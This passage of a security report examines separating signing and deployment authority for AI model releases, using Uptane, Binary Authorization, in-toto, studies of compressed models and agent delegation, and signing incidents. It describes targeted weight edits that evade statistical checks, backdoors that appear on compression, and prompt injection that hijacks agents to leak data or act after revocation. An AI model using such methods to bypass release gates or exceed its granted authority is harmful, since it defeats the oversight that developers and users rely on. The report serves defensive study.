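A separate monitoring feature can reveal some of these gaps afterwards. According to Google Cloud's *Continuous validation overview*, it checks running containers at least every 24 hours and keeps logging violations until the container stops. It never stops a container itself. It is useful after an emergency because it keeps reporting the unapproved image, whereas the label produces only one log entry. It also reports images whose attestations are no longer valid. Google Cloud's *Use the SLSA check* describes the feature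 as being in preview.

The monitor has its own policy, whose logic differs from the gate's. A signature from any key listed in an attestation check satisfies that check. A developer who copied version 7's four public keys into one check would get no warning about an image that had only the artefact signature. The monitor's policy needs four checks, one per key, because an image must pass all the checks in a set.

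### Uptane: vouching for software and choosing where it goes

Uptane is a standard for updating software in cars and other ground vehicles, which contain many small computers that control parts such as the brakes and locks. It uses the roles of The Update Framework (TUF) in each of two separate repositories. The Image repository stores the software images and the signed metadata used to verify them. The Director repository specifies which image each computer in each vehicle should install. Under the standard, people mainly control the Image repository, while automated programs run the Director repository using a private database of vehicles.

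Before installing anything, the vehicle's main computer carries out what Uptane calls full verification.

1. It reads the time from a secure source.
2. It checks the Director's signed files and finds the image that the Director has chosen for each computer.
3. It checks the Image repository's signed files and looks for an image with the same name.
4. It compares the two descriptions. The length and digests must match, and so must any other fields that the manufacturer has marked for comparison, such as the hardware model.
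5. If the manufacturer uses release numbers, it refuses an image with a lower number than the previous one.

An attacker who controls the Director repository can choose only among images already signed with the Image repository's keys, but might still choose a combination that nobody has tested together. An attacker with the Image repository's keys can sign malicious software but cannot tell any vehicle to install it. Uptane's threat model assumes that an attacker may compromise either repository but not both.

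Uptane's split between its Image repository and its Director is the closest parallel to separating version 7's safety approval from its deployment order. The Image repository signs statements about what the software is and the Director signs statements about where it should go, whereas all the signers in Binary Authorization sign the same text about an image. Uptane's deployment advice gives two weeks and a month as example intervals between changes to the Image repository, while the Director signs new instructions whenever a vehicle requests them. An AI developer has a similar need, because people should take time over a safety approval, but a program may have to move an approved model between data centres within minutes.

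The parallel is limited because the Image repository's signatures cover the origin and contents of software, not its safety. Uptane explicitly leaves malware inside a trusted package out of scope. However, a manufacturer can require several roles, such as a supplier's engineers and its quality assurance team, to sign the same description of an image. Uptane supports this through TAP 3, a mechanism that plain TUF 1.x lacks. If a safety team were one of the required roles, the Image repository would come close to holding both the artefact and the safety signatures.

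Release numbers could also stop someone who steals only the deployment key for version 7 from serving an older, weaker release. If each safety approval carried a release number, the gate could refuse any approval numbered below the highest it had already accepted. A legitimate return to an older release would then need a new approval with a higher number, so the safety team should sign one in advance for a fallback release.

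### How many keys, and where they are

Uptane's deployment advice gives example thresholds. An online key is one that a program on a connected server can use, while an offline key is one the repository cannot reach.

| Role | Image repository | Director repository |
|---|---|---|
| Root | 5 of 8, offline | 5 of 8, offline |
| Targets | 3 of 4, offline | One key, online |
| Snapshot and timestamp | 1 of 2 each, usually online | One key each, online |
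| A supplier with delegated authority | At least 1 of 2, offline | Not allowed |

The Director has only one key for each of its three automated roles because an intruder who takes over the server could use every online key on it anyway.

A supplier's second key is mainly a spare in case the first is lost. Uptane recommends a higher signature threshold for suppliers whose software runs on more of the vehicle's computers. A similar rule for version 7 might require more signatures to approve the model for every customer than for a small trial.

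The system is weakest in computers that lack the processing power for full verification, because the standard lets them check only the Director's list of chosen images. The main computer still performs the full check for them, but an attacker who controls the Director and can tamper with messages inside the car may be able to install malicious software on them. An AI developer would create the same weakness by letting a small test server check the deployment order but not the safety approval.

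Recovery from a key theft is also harder than the division of keys suggests. If the Director's online keys are stolen, the manufacturer can use the root keys to replace them, but Uptane advises manufacturers to consider updating every vehicle by hand, for instance at dealerships. Recovery would be easier for an AI developer that runs its own servers, but harder for one that publishes its weights, because it cannot update every downloaded copy by hand.

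### Separate roles under one person's control

A product can implement all these roles and still leave them under one party's control. Torizon Cloud, an update service from the hardware company Toradex, follows the Uptane standard. Torizon's *Hardening the software supply chain with a Yubikey* describes a Toradex intern's work on a repository whose signing keys the company initially held online. With the keys held there, someone who took over the customer's account could upload any software and send it to all the customer's devices. The intern moved the signing to a YubiKey, a small device that never releases its private keys, but first had to work out several settings the official documentation did not cover.

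*Offline Factory TUF Keys* describes a similar initial setup at Foundries.io, which also sells a device update service. The company generates each customer's first root key and stores it on its own servers, and the customer's administrator must then replace it with one kept offline. Replacing a key requires both a signature from the current root key and the customer's login, so a thief who has only one of them cannot replace the key. In both products, the customer gets the full benefit of separate keys only after extra work.

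One account was the only signer for both the root and targets roles of a TUF repository at Thomson Reuters, with one signature required for each, according to a status page generated on 9 June 2026 (Thomson Reuters, 2026). An online key signed for the snapshot and timestamp roles. Anyone who could sign as that account could have replaced every key in the repository, so dividing authority among four roles added little protection. The company may have changed this since then, and a single signer may be acceptable if little depends on the repository.

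### Lit Protocol: approval before the keys arrive

Lit Protocol runs a key-management service for blockchain applications. The service works inside an enclave, a protected part of a server that is meant to keep its contents secret even from the server's operator. Lit Protocol requires two separate actions to release a new version.

A public blockchain holds a list of approved software, which four governance keys control. Adding the hash of a new configuration requires approval from two of the four keys. An automated build system then installs the new version and restarts the server. When the enclave starts, it requests its secret keys from a separate service and receives them only if its hash is on the list. An unapproved version can therefore start but cannot serve anyone, and an approved version has no effect until it is installed.

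This differs from an ordinary gate, which an administrator might switch off. An AI developer could apply the same idea by encrypting version 7's weights and releasing the decryption key only to servers whose exact configuration has a safety approval. An engineer who bypassed the gate could then start a server but couldn't decrypt the model on it. The protection would fail if anyone could copy the decrypted weights from an approved server.

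A hash means nothing to a human reader, so before approving one, Lit Protocol's signers are supposed to confirm that the build system made the software from reviewed code, recompute the hash themselves and read the changes since the last release. The blockchain cannot show whether they made these checks.

Another weakness is that an approval takes effect as soon as two signers execute it, with no waiting period in which others could object. Old hashes also stay on the list until two signers remove them, so whoever controls deployment can return to an earlier version without a new approval. This makes rollback quick, but it also lets a thief bring back a version with a known fault if nobody has removed its hash. Uptane's release numbers address this problem but make rollback slower.

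Lit Protocol also depends on another company, Phala, where two of three keys govern the list of permitted operating systems and key services. Counting only Lit Protocol's own signers would therefore leave out people who can affect its security. Customers who run the software themselves can set their own threshold and add a waiting period.

### in-toto layouts

The systems described so far check a finished product. in-toto, the framework that supplies the statement format for model signatures, can also check the steps that produced it. The project's owner signs a layout, a file that lists the production steps and the keys allowed to sign for each one. Whoever carries out a step signs a record of its input and output files, with their digests. A step can require several signers.

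A layout for version 7 might look like this.

| Step | Permitted key | Files in | Files out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | Provenance key | Datasets and training code | Weights |
| Package | Artefact key | The weights from training, the system prompt and the classifier settings | The release files |
| Review | Safety key | The release files from packaging | A signed review report |

Before accepting the release, the verifier checks that the layout carries the owner's signature and has not expired. It then checks that a permitted key signed each record and that the file digests match from one step to the next. If someone swapped the weights between training and packaging, the mismatched digests would reveal the swap even if the artefact key had signed the result, whereas four unconnected signatures on the finished files would not.

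The deployment order does not fit well into an in-toto layout, because a layout describes how files were made, not where to run them. Uptane is strong at specifying where files should run, and its standard names in-toto as a good partner for dealing with attacks on the build process. In-toto's weak point is the owner's key, because whoever holds it can sign a new layout that leaves out a review step, much like someone who can edit the release gate's policy.

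### Signing at AI companies

Some AI developers require two people to approve sensitive changes, but this is a rule for staff, and a server does not necessarily check that they followed it. NVIDIA and Anthropic have described signing systems that cover other parts of the problem.

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, using the OMS format. OpenSSF published the OMS specification in June 2025, so the earliest signatures presumably used a draft. Customers can use a signature to confirm that NVIDIA published the model and that nobody has altered it since. According to NVIDIA's description of its security practices, the signing process also covers supporting code, documentation and datasets. The company also signs its container images.

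In version 7's terms, this is the artefact key's role, and the signature does not record a safety decision or an order to deploy the model. Checking the signature is up to the customer. NIM, NVIDIA's software for running models, automatically compares downloaded files with checksums, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes the signature check as a separate step for users to carry out with other tools. Checksums are good at finding damaged downloads, but if an intruder replaced both a model and its checksums, only the signature check would detect the change.

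In an entry dated 19 October 2026 in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic reports building a prototype that checks that outputs come from a specific set of model weights. The prototype runs on production inference, the process of generating answers for real users. If it works as described, it can confirm which loaded model produced an output, which file signatures cannot do.

While building the prototype, Anthropic also began signing all its internal traffic of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and produces. Through this signing it has found one integrity fault, which it calls extremely rare and benign. Anthropic first called the project "provable inference" but now prefers "inference verification", because it wants high assurance that nobody has altered the token stream and sees several ways to get it.

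Both systems could work as intended without any separation of authority. The prototype compares the outputs with an expected set of weights, which someone has to choose. If one engineer could both load an unreviewed model and register it as the expected one, the check would pass. A developer could prevent this by having the verifier take the expected digest from a valid safety approval. Anthropic's entry, which is the company's own account, does not describe such a link or identify who controls the signing keys.

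### What these systems can and cannot show

Deployed systems are good evidence that separation is workable. Binary Authorization can block an image when one of several signatures is missing, and Lit Protocol releases software through two independent actions. Uptane also has open-source and commercial implementations. Anthropic's experience suggests signing can cover a very large volume of internal traffic, but the company has not published the cost.

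Weaknesses in these systems often come from permissions that the designers included on purpose, such as an exempt folder, an emergency label or an old approval that still works. Others come from the starting configuration, such as root keys that stay online until the customer moves them. Few involve forging a signature. An AI developer reviewing its own gate should therefore begin with the list of people who can get past it without a signature. Product documentation can describe the possible ways around the gate, but the developer needs its own logs to find out how often staff use them.

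Neither kind of record can show how many attacks the separation has stopped. A release may be refused because of an attack, but also because a colleague forgot to request a signature or a key service was briefly offline. The payments company Block met this problem when it built its own signature check for containers, and its engineers wanted the system to distinguish policy violations from temporary faults in other services. Even a perfect count of refusals would miss attackers who gave up when they saw the check and those who bypassed it unnoticed. Anthropic's single benign fault shows that its signatures can detect a change in the traffic, but not whether anyone has attempted a malicious change.

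## Experiments on what signatures and delegations enforce

Experimenters can learn more about a release gate by deliberately altering a file or hijacking an agent and checking what gets through than by reading the gate's log of refusals, which leaves out anything it missed. For a model release, the basic test is whether the model that runs is the one the developer signed.

### Compressed copies of signed models

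People who run a model on their own computers often use a quantised copy, usually made by a third party, instead of the files the developer signed. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, often about 4 instead of 16, so the model needs less memory. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) studied copies in GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models locally.

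The developer's signature covers the digest of the original weights. A compressed copy has a different digest, so a user can't use that signature to tell a faithful copy from an altered one. The person who made the copy can sign it too, but their signature shows only where the copy came from. Somebody who added a backdoor while compressing the model could also produce a valid signature. A verifier can link the copy to the original only by repeating the compression from the signed weights and comparing the result with the copy.

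Liu and Tsai write the copy Q as the output of a transformation T:

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E).

W is the original weights. θ is the recipe, which sets the precision of each part of the model. C is the calibration data, which consists of statistics about which weights matter most. The compressor gathers these by running the model on sample text. M covers the other components, such as the tokenizer and chat template. E is the environment, which consists of the version of the compression program, the compiler and its settings, and the type of processor. If any of these differs, the verifier may get different bytes even if the copy is honest.

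An August 2026 survey covered the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Two contained no GGUF weights. For each of the other 198, the survey checked the header of one file and the model card. None recorded the environment in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the compression, although 19 cards gave the version of the program used. In 148 cases, the source weights and any calibration data were available, so only the record of the environment was missing.

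GGUF has no field for the environment, which makes the result of 0 out of 198 less surprising. The result doesn't mean that anyone had tampered with these files or that nobody could reproduce them.

### Rebuilding eight files

To find out what was missing, Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories whose publisher discloses more than most. They tested on x86 processors, which are common in servers, and arm64 processors, such as Apple's. The table shows how many of each model's tensors (the blocks of numbers that make up its weights) exactly matched the published file.

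| Model and precision | Tensors | Matched using the card alone (x86) | Best match with the missing settings (x86) | Best match with the missing settings (arm64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, 4-bit | 335 | 260 | 335 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, 4-bit | 335 | 260 | 335 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, 4-bit | 441 | 341 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit | 339 | 170 | 170 | 141 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, 8-bit | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 |
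| Qwen3.5-2B, 8-bit | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, 8-bit | 441 | 393 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 8-bit | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 |

The card alone was enough to fully reproduce one of the eight files. Adding two further settings raised that to seven on x86 and five on arm64.

One of these settings was the exact recipe. The cards gave only the name of a standard preset, but the publisher had kept some tensors at higher precision. A verifier can recover the recipe from the file's own header, which lists the precision of each tensor. For the smallest model, all 23 published versions could be reproduced with the recipe, but none from the preset's name alone.

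The other setting controls how the compiler handles arithmetic. For each small block of weights, the compression program searches for the scale factor that gives the smallest error. Some processors calculate a × b + c in one step and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. When two scale factors are almost equally good, this tiny difference can change which one the program picks and therefore which bytes it stores. In a separate test of four compression types, ordinary builds for the two kinds of processor produced different files for three of them. Switching off the combined step made all four match.

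Switching it off barely affects quality. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, went from 10.744 to 10.750, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A proposal to switch it off by default in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

The one file that could not be reproduced on either processor came from an older version of the program, which adapts itself to the machine that compiles it. Recomputing the calibration data for the smallest model also failed to reproduce the original. None of the 186 entries matched, although the typical difference was only about 0.005%. Using the recomputed data changed 141 of the 335 tensors in the compressed model, so the publisher has to supply the original calibration data.

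The trial covered only eight files, all from one publisher who used one compression program, and the largest model had 7 billion parameters. It shows that some recent files can be rebuilt exactly, but not how often this would work across the whole site.

### Why a near match is not enough

A verifier who cannot reproduce a file exactly might accept one that is nearly the same. Liu and Tsai tested this idea on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Honest builds on different processors disagreed on 0.22% of its weights, mostly by very small amounts. Random tampering usually moved a weight further, so a statistical test could detect it if it changed enough weights. But a verifier who had to allow for several possible build environments would miss up to about two million small random edits.

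Targeted edits were harder to catch. They changed only the numbers that represent a single word, and every change stayed below the test's threshold. For the prompt "the opposite of hot is", the model's top answer became "hot". The method worked on two prompts and failed on a third. The examples are harmless, but they show that an attacker can change an answer without triggering any of the study's three statistical tests.

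This is a problem for Sharif's draft, which lets a compression record include an error tolerance for each layer, because a tolerance would accept edits of this kind. The draft is still active, since Liu and Tsai cite a second version dated 26 August 2026.

Checking a random sample of the file doesn't solve the problem either. If an attacker alters m of a model's N blocks, and a verifier rebuilds k blocks chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one altered block is

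P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k) ≥ 1 − e^(−km/N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A model with 7 billion parameters has about 27 million blocks. If 100 of them are altered, a verifier needs to rebuild about 810,000 for a 95% chance of detection. If only one is altered, the verifier has to rebuild 95% of the model.

### The signed manifest and the safety approval

Liu and Tsai propose that whoever compresses a model should sign a manifest of everything that went into the process. Another person can use this manifest to repeat the compression, which the manifest of file digests in OMS does not allow.

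| Item in the manifest | What it fixes | Why a verifier needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Digest of the source weights | Which model the compressor started from | Without it, nothing links the copy to the signed original |
| Recipe | The precision of each tensor | The preset's name reproduced none of the 23 versions |
| Calibration data | The exact statistics used | Recomputing them changed 141 of 335 tensors |
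| Environment | Program version, compiler settings and processor type | Ordinary builds disagreed on three of four compression types |
| Other components | Tokenizer, chat template and metadata | They go into the finished file together with the weights |

Independent rebuilders would repeat the compression and publish signed reports of a match or mismatch in a transparency log. Ordinary users could then check the log instead of rebuilding the model. In version 7's terms, the manifest is a provenance statement, so the provenance key would sign it. The paper tested the rebuilding but did not build this reporting system.

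A safety approval for version 7 has to identify the exact form that the developer will serve, or the original together with a verified transformation. Suppose the safety team tests the 16-bit weights and the operations team serves a 4-bit copy to save money. If the approval contains only the digest of the 16-bit files, a strict gate will refuse the copy. If the developer loosens the gate to accept "version 7 in any precision", a thief can substitute an altered copy.

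The simplest remedy is for the safety team to test the 4-bit files and sign their digest. This works even if nobody can reproduce the files. A verified transformation is more useful when another company makes the 4-bit copy, because the developer can then confirm that the company added nothing.

Verifying the transformation doesn't make the compressed model safe, however. Liu and Tsai cite an attack called *Mind the Gap*, in which someone prepares a full-precision model that behaves normally until it is compressed. An honest rebuilder would reproduce the harmful copy exactly and report a match. Liu and Tsai's preliminary attempt to run the attack on a small model failed, but earlier researchers had demonstrated it. The safety team should therefore test the compressed model even if it trusts the compression.

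Editing any file that a signature does not cover, such as a chat template, can also change the model's behaviour without changing the signed weights.

### The cost of checking at every load

A server can check a digest once, when it downloads a model, or every time it loads the model. Checking at every load is safer because it can detect changes made to the stored files after the download, but it requires hashing all the weights each time.

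*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) measured how long it takes to hash a model and tried to reduce that time by moving the work from the main processor (CPU) to the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model. The largest model tested, GPT2-XL, has 1.6 billion parameters and takes up 8.6 GB. Hashing it on the CPU took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. At the slowest speed, a 100 GB model would take about five minutes, though this extrapolates well beyond the models tested.

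A standard hash function works through a file in order, which suits a CPU but leaves most of a GPU idle. Sentry cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes thousands of blocks at once and combines the results in a Merkle tree. The signer and the verifier have to use the same tree, because its root differs from an ordinary digest of the file.

The fastest version was between 11 and 269 times as fast as the CPU, depending on the model and hash function. The gains were smaller for SHA-256 because modern CPUs have special instructions for it. The fastest version hashes the weights in place in GPU memory and needed 54 MB of extra space for GPT2-XL. An alternative that first copied all the weights into one continuous area needed an extra 8.6 GB, which a server with a nearly full GPU might not have.

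Signatures add very little computing time. Signing one model digest took about 9 milliseconds. In a test with datasets from 128 providers, Gan and Ghodsi verified all the signatures in 128 milliseconds. These timings support the earlier point that a gate can check four signatures instead of one with no noticeable delay.

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, by Intel researchers, makes larger claims. It says that checking a 100 GB model takes several minutes on a CPU and seconds on a GPU, but it publishes no timings to support this. Some of its figures also disagree, since it estimates that a CPU could check 10,000 models of 50 GB each in 50 to 100 hours, which works out at only 36 to 72 seconds per 100 GB.

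The GPU claim is still plausible. If Sentry's best speedup held at 100 GB, hashing would take about a second. Moving the weights to the GPU would take longer, about three seconds at the link speed of 32 GB per second that the Intel paper gives for current hardware. The check would then add little to the loading time.

Even a five-minute check on a CPU is acceptable for a server that loads its model once a day. The delay matters more for a service that starts extra servers when traffic rises suddenly. Its operators may be tempted to reuse the result of an earlier check, but the Intel paper warns that a stored result goes out of date if someone changes the files afterwards. Faster hashing removes most of the reason to take this risk.

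If the CPU checks the weights before copying them to the GPU, an attacker with access to the connection or to GPU memory could alter them after the check. Sentry avoids this by checking the weights after they arrive, but it assumes that the checking program is secure, and it does not detect changes made while the model is running. The Intel design would repeat the check during operation and use hardware attestation to verify the checking program, but the attestation depends on a secure link between CPU and GPU that the paper describes as a future capability.

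Small files take much less computation to check than the weights. The file that holds version 7's cut-off might be a few hundred bytes, so a server could compare it with the safety approval every minute, even if it hashed the weights only when loading them.

### Delegation in multi-agent systems

File checks show what a server is running, but not whether the person or program that changed a setting was authorised to do so. The engineer on duty in the earlier example was a person with clearly limited authority, but companies increasingly delegate work to AI agents, which may pass parts of it to other agents. An agent is an unusual delegate because an attacker can take it over through prompt injection, hiding instructions in an email, document or web page that the model follows when it reads them.

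In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) asked whether a system can limit an agent even when an attacker fully controls the model's output. They set eight requirements and compared three popular agent frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) against them, along with the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools.

| Requirement | LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen | MCP |
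|---|---|---|
| Every grant traces back to a person | No | Partly |
| Each delegation can only narrow authority | No | No |
| A stolen credential is useless to anyone else | No | Partly |
| Credentials are short-lived | No | Yes |
| The system replaces keys automatically | No | Partly |
| Revocation quickly reaches every checkpoint | No | Partly |
| A tamper-evident log covers every privileged action | No | No |
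| Something other than the model decides what is authorised | No | Partly |

The paper bases the table's ratings for LangGraph on running it with a scripted agent, where it carried out actions outside the agent's task. The ratings for CrewAI and AutoGen come from inspecting their code, and those for MCP come from reading its specification. A second table in the paper rates MCP differently on key replacement, revocation and logging, so these ratings depend partly on judgement. The three frameworks do not claim to be authorisation systems. The paper finds that developers who use their default settings have to add these protections themselves.

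Standards don't guarantee good practice either. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey that found over 40% of 7,973 live MCP servers offered tools without authentication.

They then built a broker, a program that stands between agents and tools and checks each action. For every delegation, it issues a new credential that is narrower, short-lived and tied to one agent. In 2,000 simulated scenarios, an agent controlled by an attacker could reach an average of 1.5 actions out of 8,100. With one broad credential shared by all agents, it could reach all 8,100. The average of 1.5 mainly reflects how narrow the simulated tasks were. The more useful result is that adding tools to the system did not increase what the agent could reach.

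The broker also withstood 11 attacks on its design, including attempts to widen a credential, use an expired one, or use one whose parent had been revoked. It accepted none of 200,000 random or altered credentials, though random guesses were unlikely to succeed. As the researchers expected, a thief who could also impersonate the agent could use its stolen credential. The researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and have not released the broker's code or tested it with a live model.

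### Authority that grows or outlives its revocation

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar checking program with live models. Each grant names its holder, its purpose, the kinds of data and operations it covers, the permitted destinations, and how many further delegations it allows. An agent can pass on only part of the authority it has. If an agent that may send a summary to the user tries to create a helper that may also send data to an outside website, DelegateGuard blocks the helper's grant, so the extra authority is never created.

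In DelegateGuard, as in The Update Framework, revoking a grant also revokes every grant derived from it. This matters because an agent may still have queued work when someone cancels the whole task. In five tests, a worker agent tried to finish an otherwise legitimate transmission after its task had been cancelled. A fixed list of permitted destinations allowed all five transmissions because the destination was still on the list, whereas DelegateGuard blocked them all.

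The main benchmark had 45 attacks, each paired with a harmless version of the same task. The attacks covered five kinds of office work, three places to hide the attacker's instructions, and three goals: sending data outside, gaining authority, and acting after revocation. DelegateGuard blocked all 45 attacks and allowed all the harmless tasks. The paper calls this a conformance check, because each attack broke a rule the program was written to enforce.

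The tests with live models are more informative. Qwen2.5-7B tried to do what the attacker wanted in 42 of the 45 cases, and Llama-3.2-3B in 44. DelegateGuard blocked every attempt. Both models are small and well behind the state of the art, so these rates may not apply to newer models.

In longer conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without DelegateGuard and in 9 of 45 with it, and all 45 harmless runs still finished. All nine leaks happened in code review, where the agent put the secret information in a public comment, which it was allowed to post. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that any checker that ignores the content of a message must allow a comment with a secret in it if it allows a harmless one, since it can't tell the two apart.

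In a related test, a filter that searched for the secret text stopped every leak but also blocked four of five harmless tasks. The paper concludes that a system needs both kinds of check whenever a permitted destination is public.

The same limit applies to version 7. A gate can fully check a change to the cut-off, because the number is the whole change. If a delegate may write new text for the system prompt, the gate can confirm the delegate's authority but can't tell whether the text is safe. Someone has to read and test the text, which is a reason to keep new prompts with the safety role.

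The prototype also leaves out expiry dates, so the tests did not cover a 72-hour delegation that ends by itself. Because the prototype keeps the status of every grant in its own table, the tests did not cover an attacker who delays a revocation notice on its way to the gate.

### Why the model must not decide

Both studies use a program separate from the agent's model to decide whether an action is authorised. If the model made that decision, an attacker who controlled its output would also control the decision. A model that refuses a malicious instruction today may also follow it after its prompt or weights change. In one email task, DelegateGuard stopped Qwen2.5-7B from sending data to an outside web address. The model tried again on its next turn, and DelegateGuard refused again, which did not depend on the model changing its behaviour after the first refusal.

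The checking program also needs facts from a source that the agent cannot control. In some tests, an agent could declare what kind of data it was sending, so a hijacked agent could label a secret message as containing nothing sensitive. Tran-Truong and colleagues therefore want the system that supplies the data to attach the labels. For the same reason, Version 7's gate works out the model's digest and the server's region itself.

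Enforcing a grant partly moves the problem to whoever decides what to grant. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one outside destination to the original grant for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded, although the checking program worked as designed. Only the attacks that used revoked authority still failed. But a person can review a short written grant before anyone uses it, whereas nobody can review in advance everything a model might decide after reading a hostile document.

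The separate check is also fast. DelegateGuard took 1 to 2 microseconds per decision and Dantuluri and Sundi's broker took about 2.6, both far less than a model needs to produce an answer. These figures exclude the work of writing and maintaining the grants.

### The missing comparison

None of these five studies compares separate keys with a single key in a model release. The delegation studies do not divide signing power. In Dantuluri and Sundi's broker, one secret protects every credential, so anyone who stole it could create any grant. DelegateGuard relies on entries in a table that the checking program controls, and its threat model assumes that attackers cannot alter them.

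A useful experiment would run the same release process with one key, with four keys held by different people, and with four keys that one administrator could use. Testers would receive the same stolen logins in each version and try to get an unapproved configuration into service. The experimenters would count the successes, measure how long legitimate releases took, and record how often a signer approved an altered request, such as one with a cut-off of 0.95 instead of 0.80.

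## Incidents in which signing or change authority failed

Without such an experiment, the closest evidence comes from real failures. In some, an intruder got a valid signature on malicious software or used a stolen key for something its owner never intended. Others did not require a signature. The details show which separations of authority might have changed the outcome.

### Fedora and Red Hat, 2008

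In August 2008, Fedora and Red Hat both found intruders on systems that signed packages, the files from which users install software. Red Hat sponsors Fedora, a free version of the Linux operating system, and sells a paid version called Red Hat Enterprise Linux.

According to *Update and Report on Fedora August 2008 Intrusion* (Frields, 2009), the intruder got into Fedora's systems with an administrator's private login key, not through a software flaw. The intruder had copied the key, which had no passphrase, from a computer outside Fedora's systems. The login key gave access to the server where staff signed packages. The signing key did have a passphrase, so the intruder built altered versions of two programs that could record passphrases as people typed them.

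| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 August, 01:00 | An administrator finishes signing packages |
| 12 August, 08:10 | The intruder installs an altered remote-login program |
| 12 August, 22:31 | The intruder installs an altered packaging program, which could capture the signing passphrase |
| 12 August, 22:51 | A scheduled job fails and alerts the administrators |
| 12 August, 22:53 | Administrators begin to look into why the packaging program has changed |
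| 13 August, 04:04 | They find proof of malicious intent |

Nobody signed a package while the altered programs were in place, so Frields concludes that the intruder never had the passphrase. If an administrator had signed one late that evening, the intruder would probably have captured the passphrase.

The administrator's login gave too much access, because it worked on the machine where Fedora signed its software. A separate signing machine that ordinary administrators could not log in to would have kept this intruder away from the key. A second signing key on the same server would not have helped much, because the altered program could have recorded both passphrases.

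Fedora found no evidence that anyone had stolen the key but replaced it anyway, because outside organisations distributed copies of its packages. Samuel and colleagues point out that Fedora delivered the new key in a package signed with the old one, so a thief with the old key could have sent users a fake replacement. A separate root key, used only to replace other keys, would have avoided this.

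Frields (2008), in *Infrastructure report, 2008-08-22 UTC 1200*, told users that Fedora's key was different from the key for Red Hat Enterprise Linux and from a third key for a set of community packages. Because the keys were separate, a thief with Fedora's key could not have signed Red Hat's paid product.

In a separate failure, an intruder got Red Hat's own signing system to sign a small number of altered OpenSSH packages, according to Red Hat's *RHSA-2008:0855* (2008). OpenSSH was an attractive target because administrators use it to log in to servers remotely. Red Hat believed that the key never left its custom hardware, but the hardware could not distinguish an intruder's request from an employee's.

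The altered packages do not seem to have reached customers. Red Hat said it was highly confident that its official distribution service had not delivered them, and warned mainly people who obtained packages elsewhere. Red Hat's *CVE-2008-3844* entry adds that, as of 27 August 2008, nobody knew of any unofficial distribution either. The power to sign a package was in practice separate from the power to send it to customers, much like version 7's artefact and deployment keys. However, this is Red Hat's own assessment, made while the investigation was still under way.

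Red Hat also had no secure way to cancel the signatures. Instead, it published a list of the altered packages and a program that customers could run to look for them (Red Hat, *OpenSSH blacklist script*, 2008). A customer who never heard of the incident would have kept trusting the packages. Version 7's gate would avoid this by checking for cancelled releases automatically.

### SolarWinds, 2020

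SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies and governments use to manage their networks. In 2020, many customers installed Orion updates that carried the company's genuine signature but contained a backdoor for attackers. The US government later attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

Attackers put malware on SolarWinds' build server that replaced a source file with a malicious version while the server was compiling Orion. The company's normal process then signed and published the result, so the attackers did not need the signing key. SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an affected version.

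The artefact signature was accurate, since SolarWinds had produced the files. If the company had given the artefact key to a different person, that person would have signed the same files. A separate deployment key would also have failed, because everyone involved wanted to release the update.

Even a provenance key might not have helped, because the malware swapped the source code on the build server itself. If that server had signed a record of its own work, the record would have listed the clean source code. An in-toto layout could also miss a swap inside a single step.

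A second build on a machine run by different administrators would have had a much better chance of exposing the tampering. The two machines would have produced different files from the same source, and SolarWinds could have stopped the release until it knew why. This works only if untampered builds give identical results. Liu and Tsai achieved this for most of the compressed models they tried, but a developer can hardly repeat a large training run to check it. For version 7, independent rebuilding is realistic for packaging and compression, but the developer would have to rely on weaker checks for training, such as having a separate machine record the digests of the data as the training servers read it.

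A safety review might also have missed the Orion malware, because it stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation. Reviewers could miss a backdoor in an AI model for the same reason.

### Microsoft, 2023

When a user logs in to a Microsoft service, an identity system issues a token, a short signed text that identifies the user to the mail server. Microsoft already used one set of keys to sign tokens for consumer accounts and another for business and government accounts.

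In May 2023, a hacking group known as Storm-0558 began forging tokens with a consumer key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The tokens opened business mailboxes as well as personal ones. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, links the group to China and counts 22 affected organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone.

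Microsoft had intended several limits on the 2016 key, and none of them worked.

| Intended limit | How Microsoft meant to apply it | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer accounts only | Mail servers would check which kind of key had signed each token | The checking code did not tell the two kinds of key apart |
| Retirement in March 2021 | Staff would remove the key | Microsoft delayed the removal after unforeseen problems in securing the consumer key systems |
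| Replacement from time to time | Staff would replace consumer keys by hand | Microsoft stopped doing this in 2021, after a major outage linked to the manual process |
| Attention to old keys | No automatic method | Nothing alerted the responsible teams to a key's age |

The first failure began when Microsoft, at customers' request, provided a single address from which programs could fetch the current public keys for both kinds of account. Microsoft did not adequately update the code libraries that it and its partners used to check tokens, so some applications, including mail, accepted tokens signed with either kind of key.

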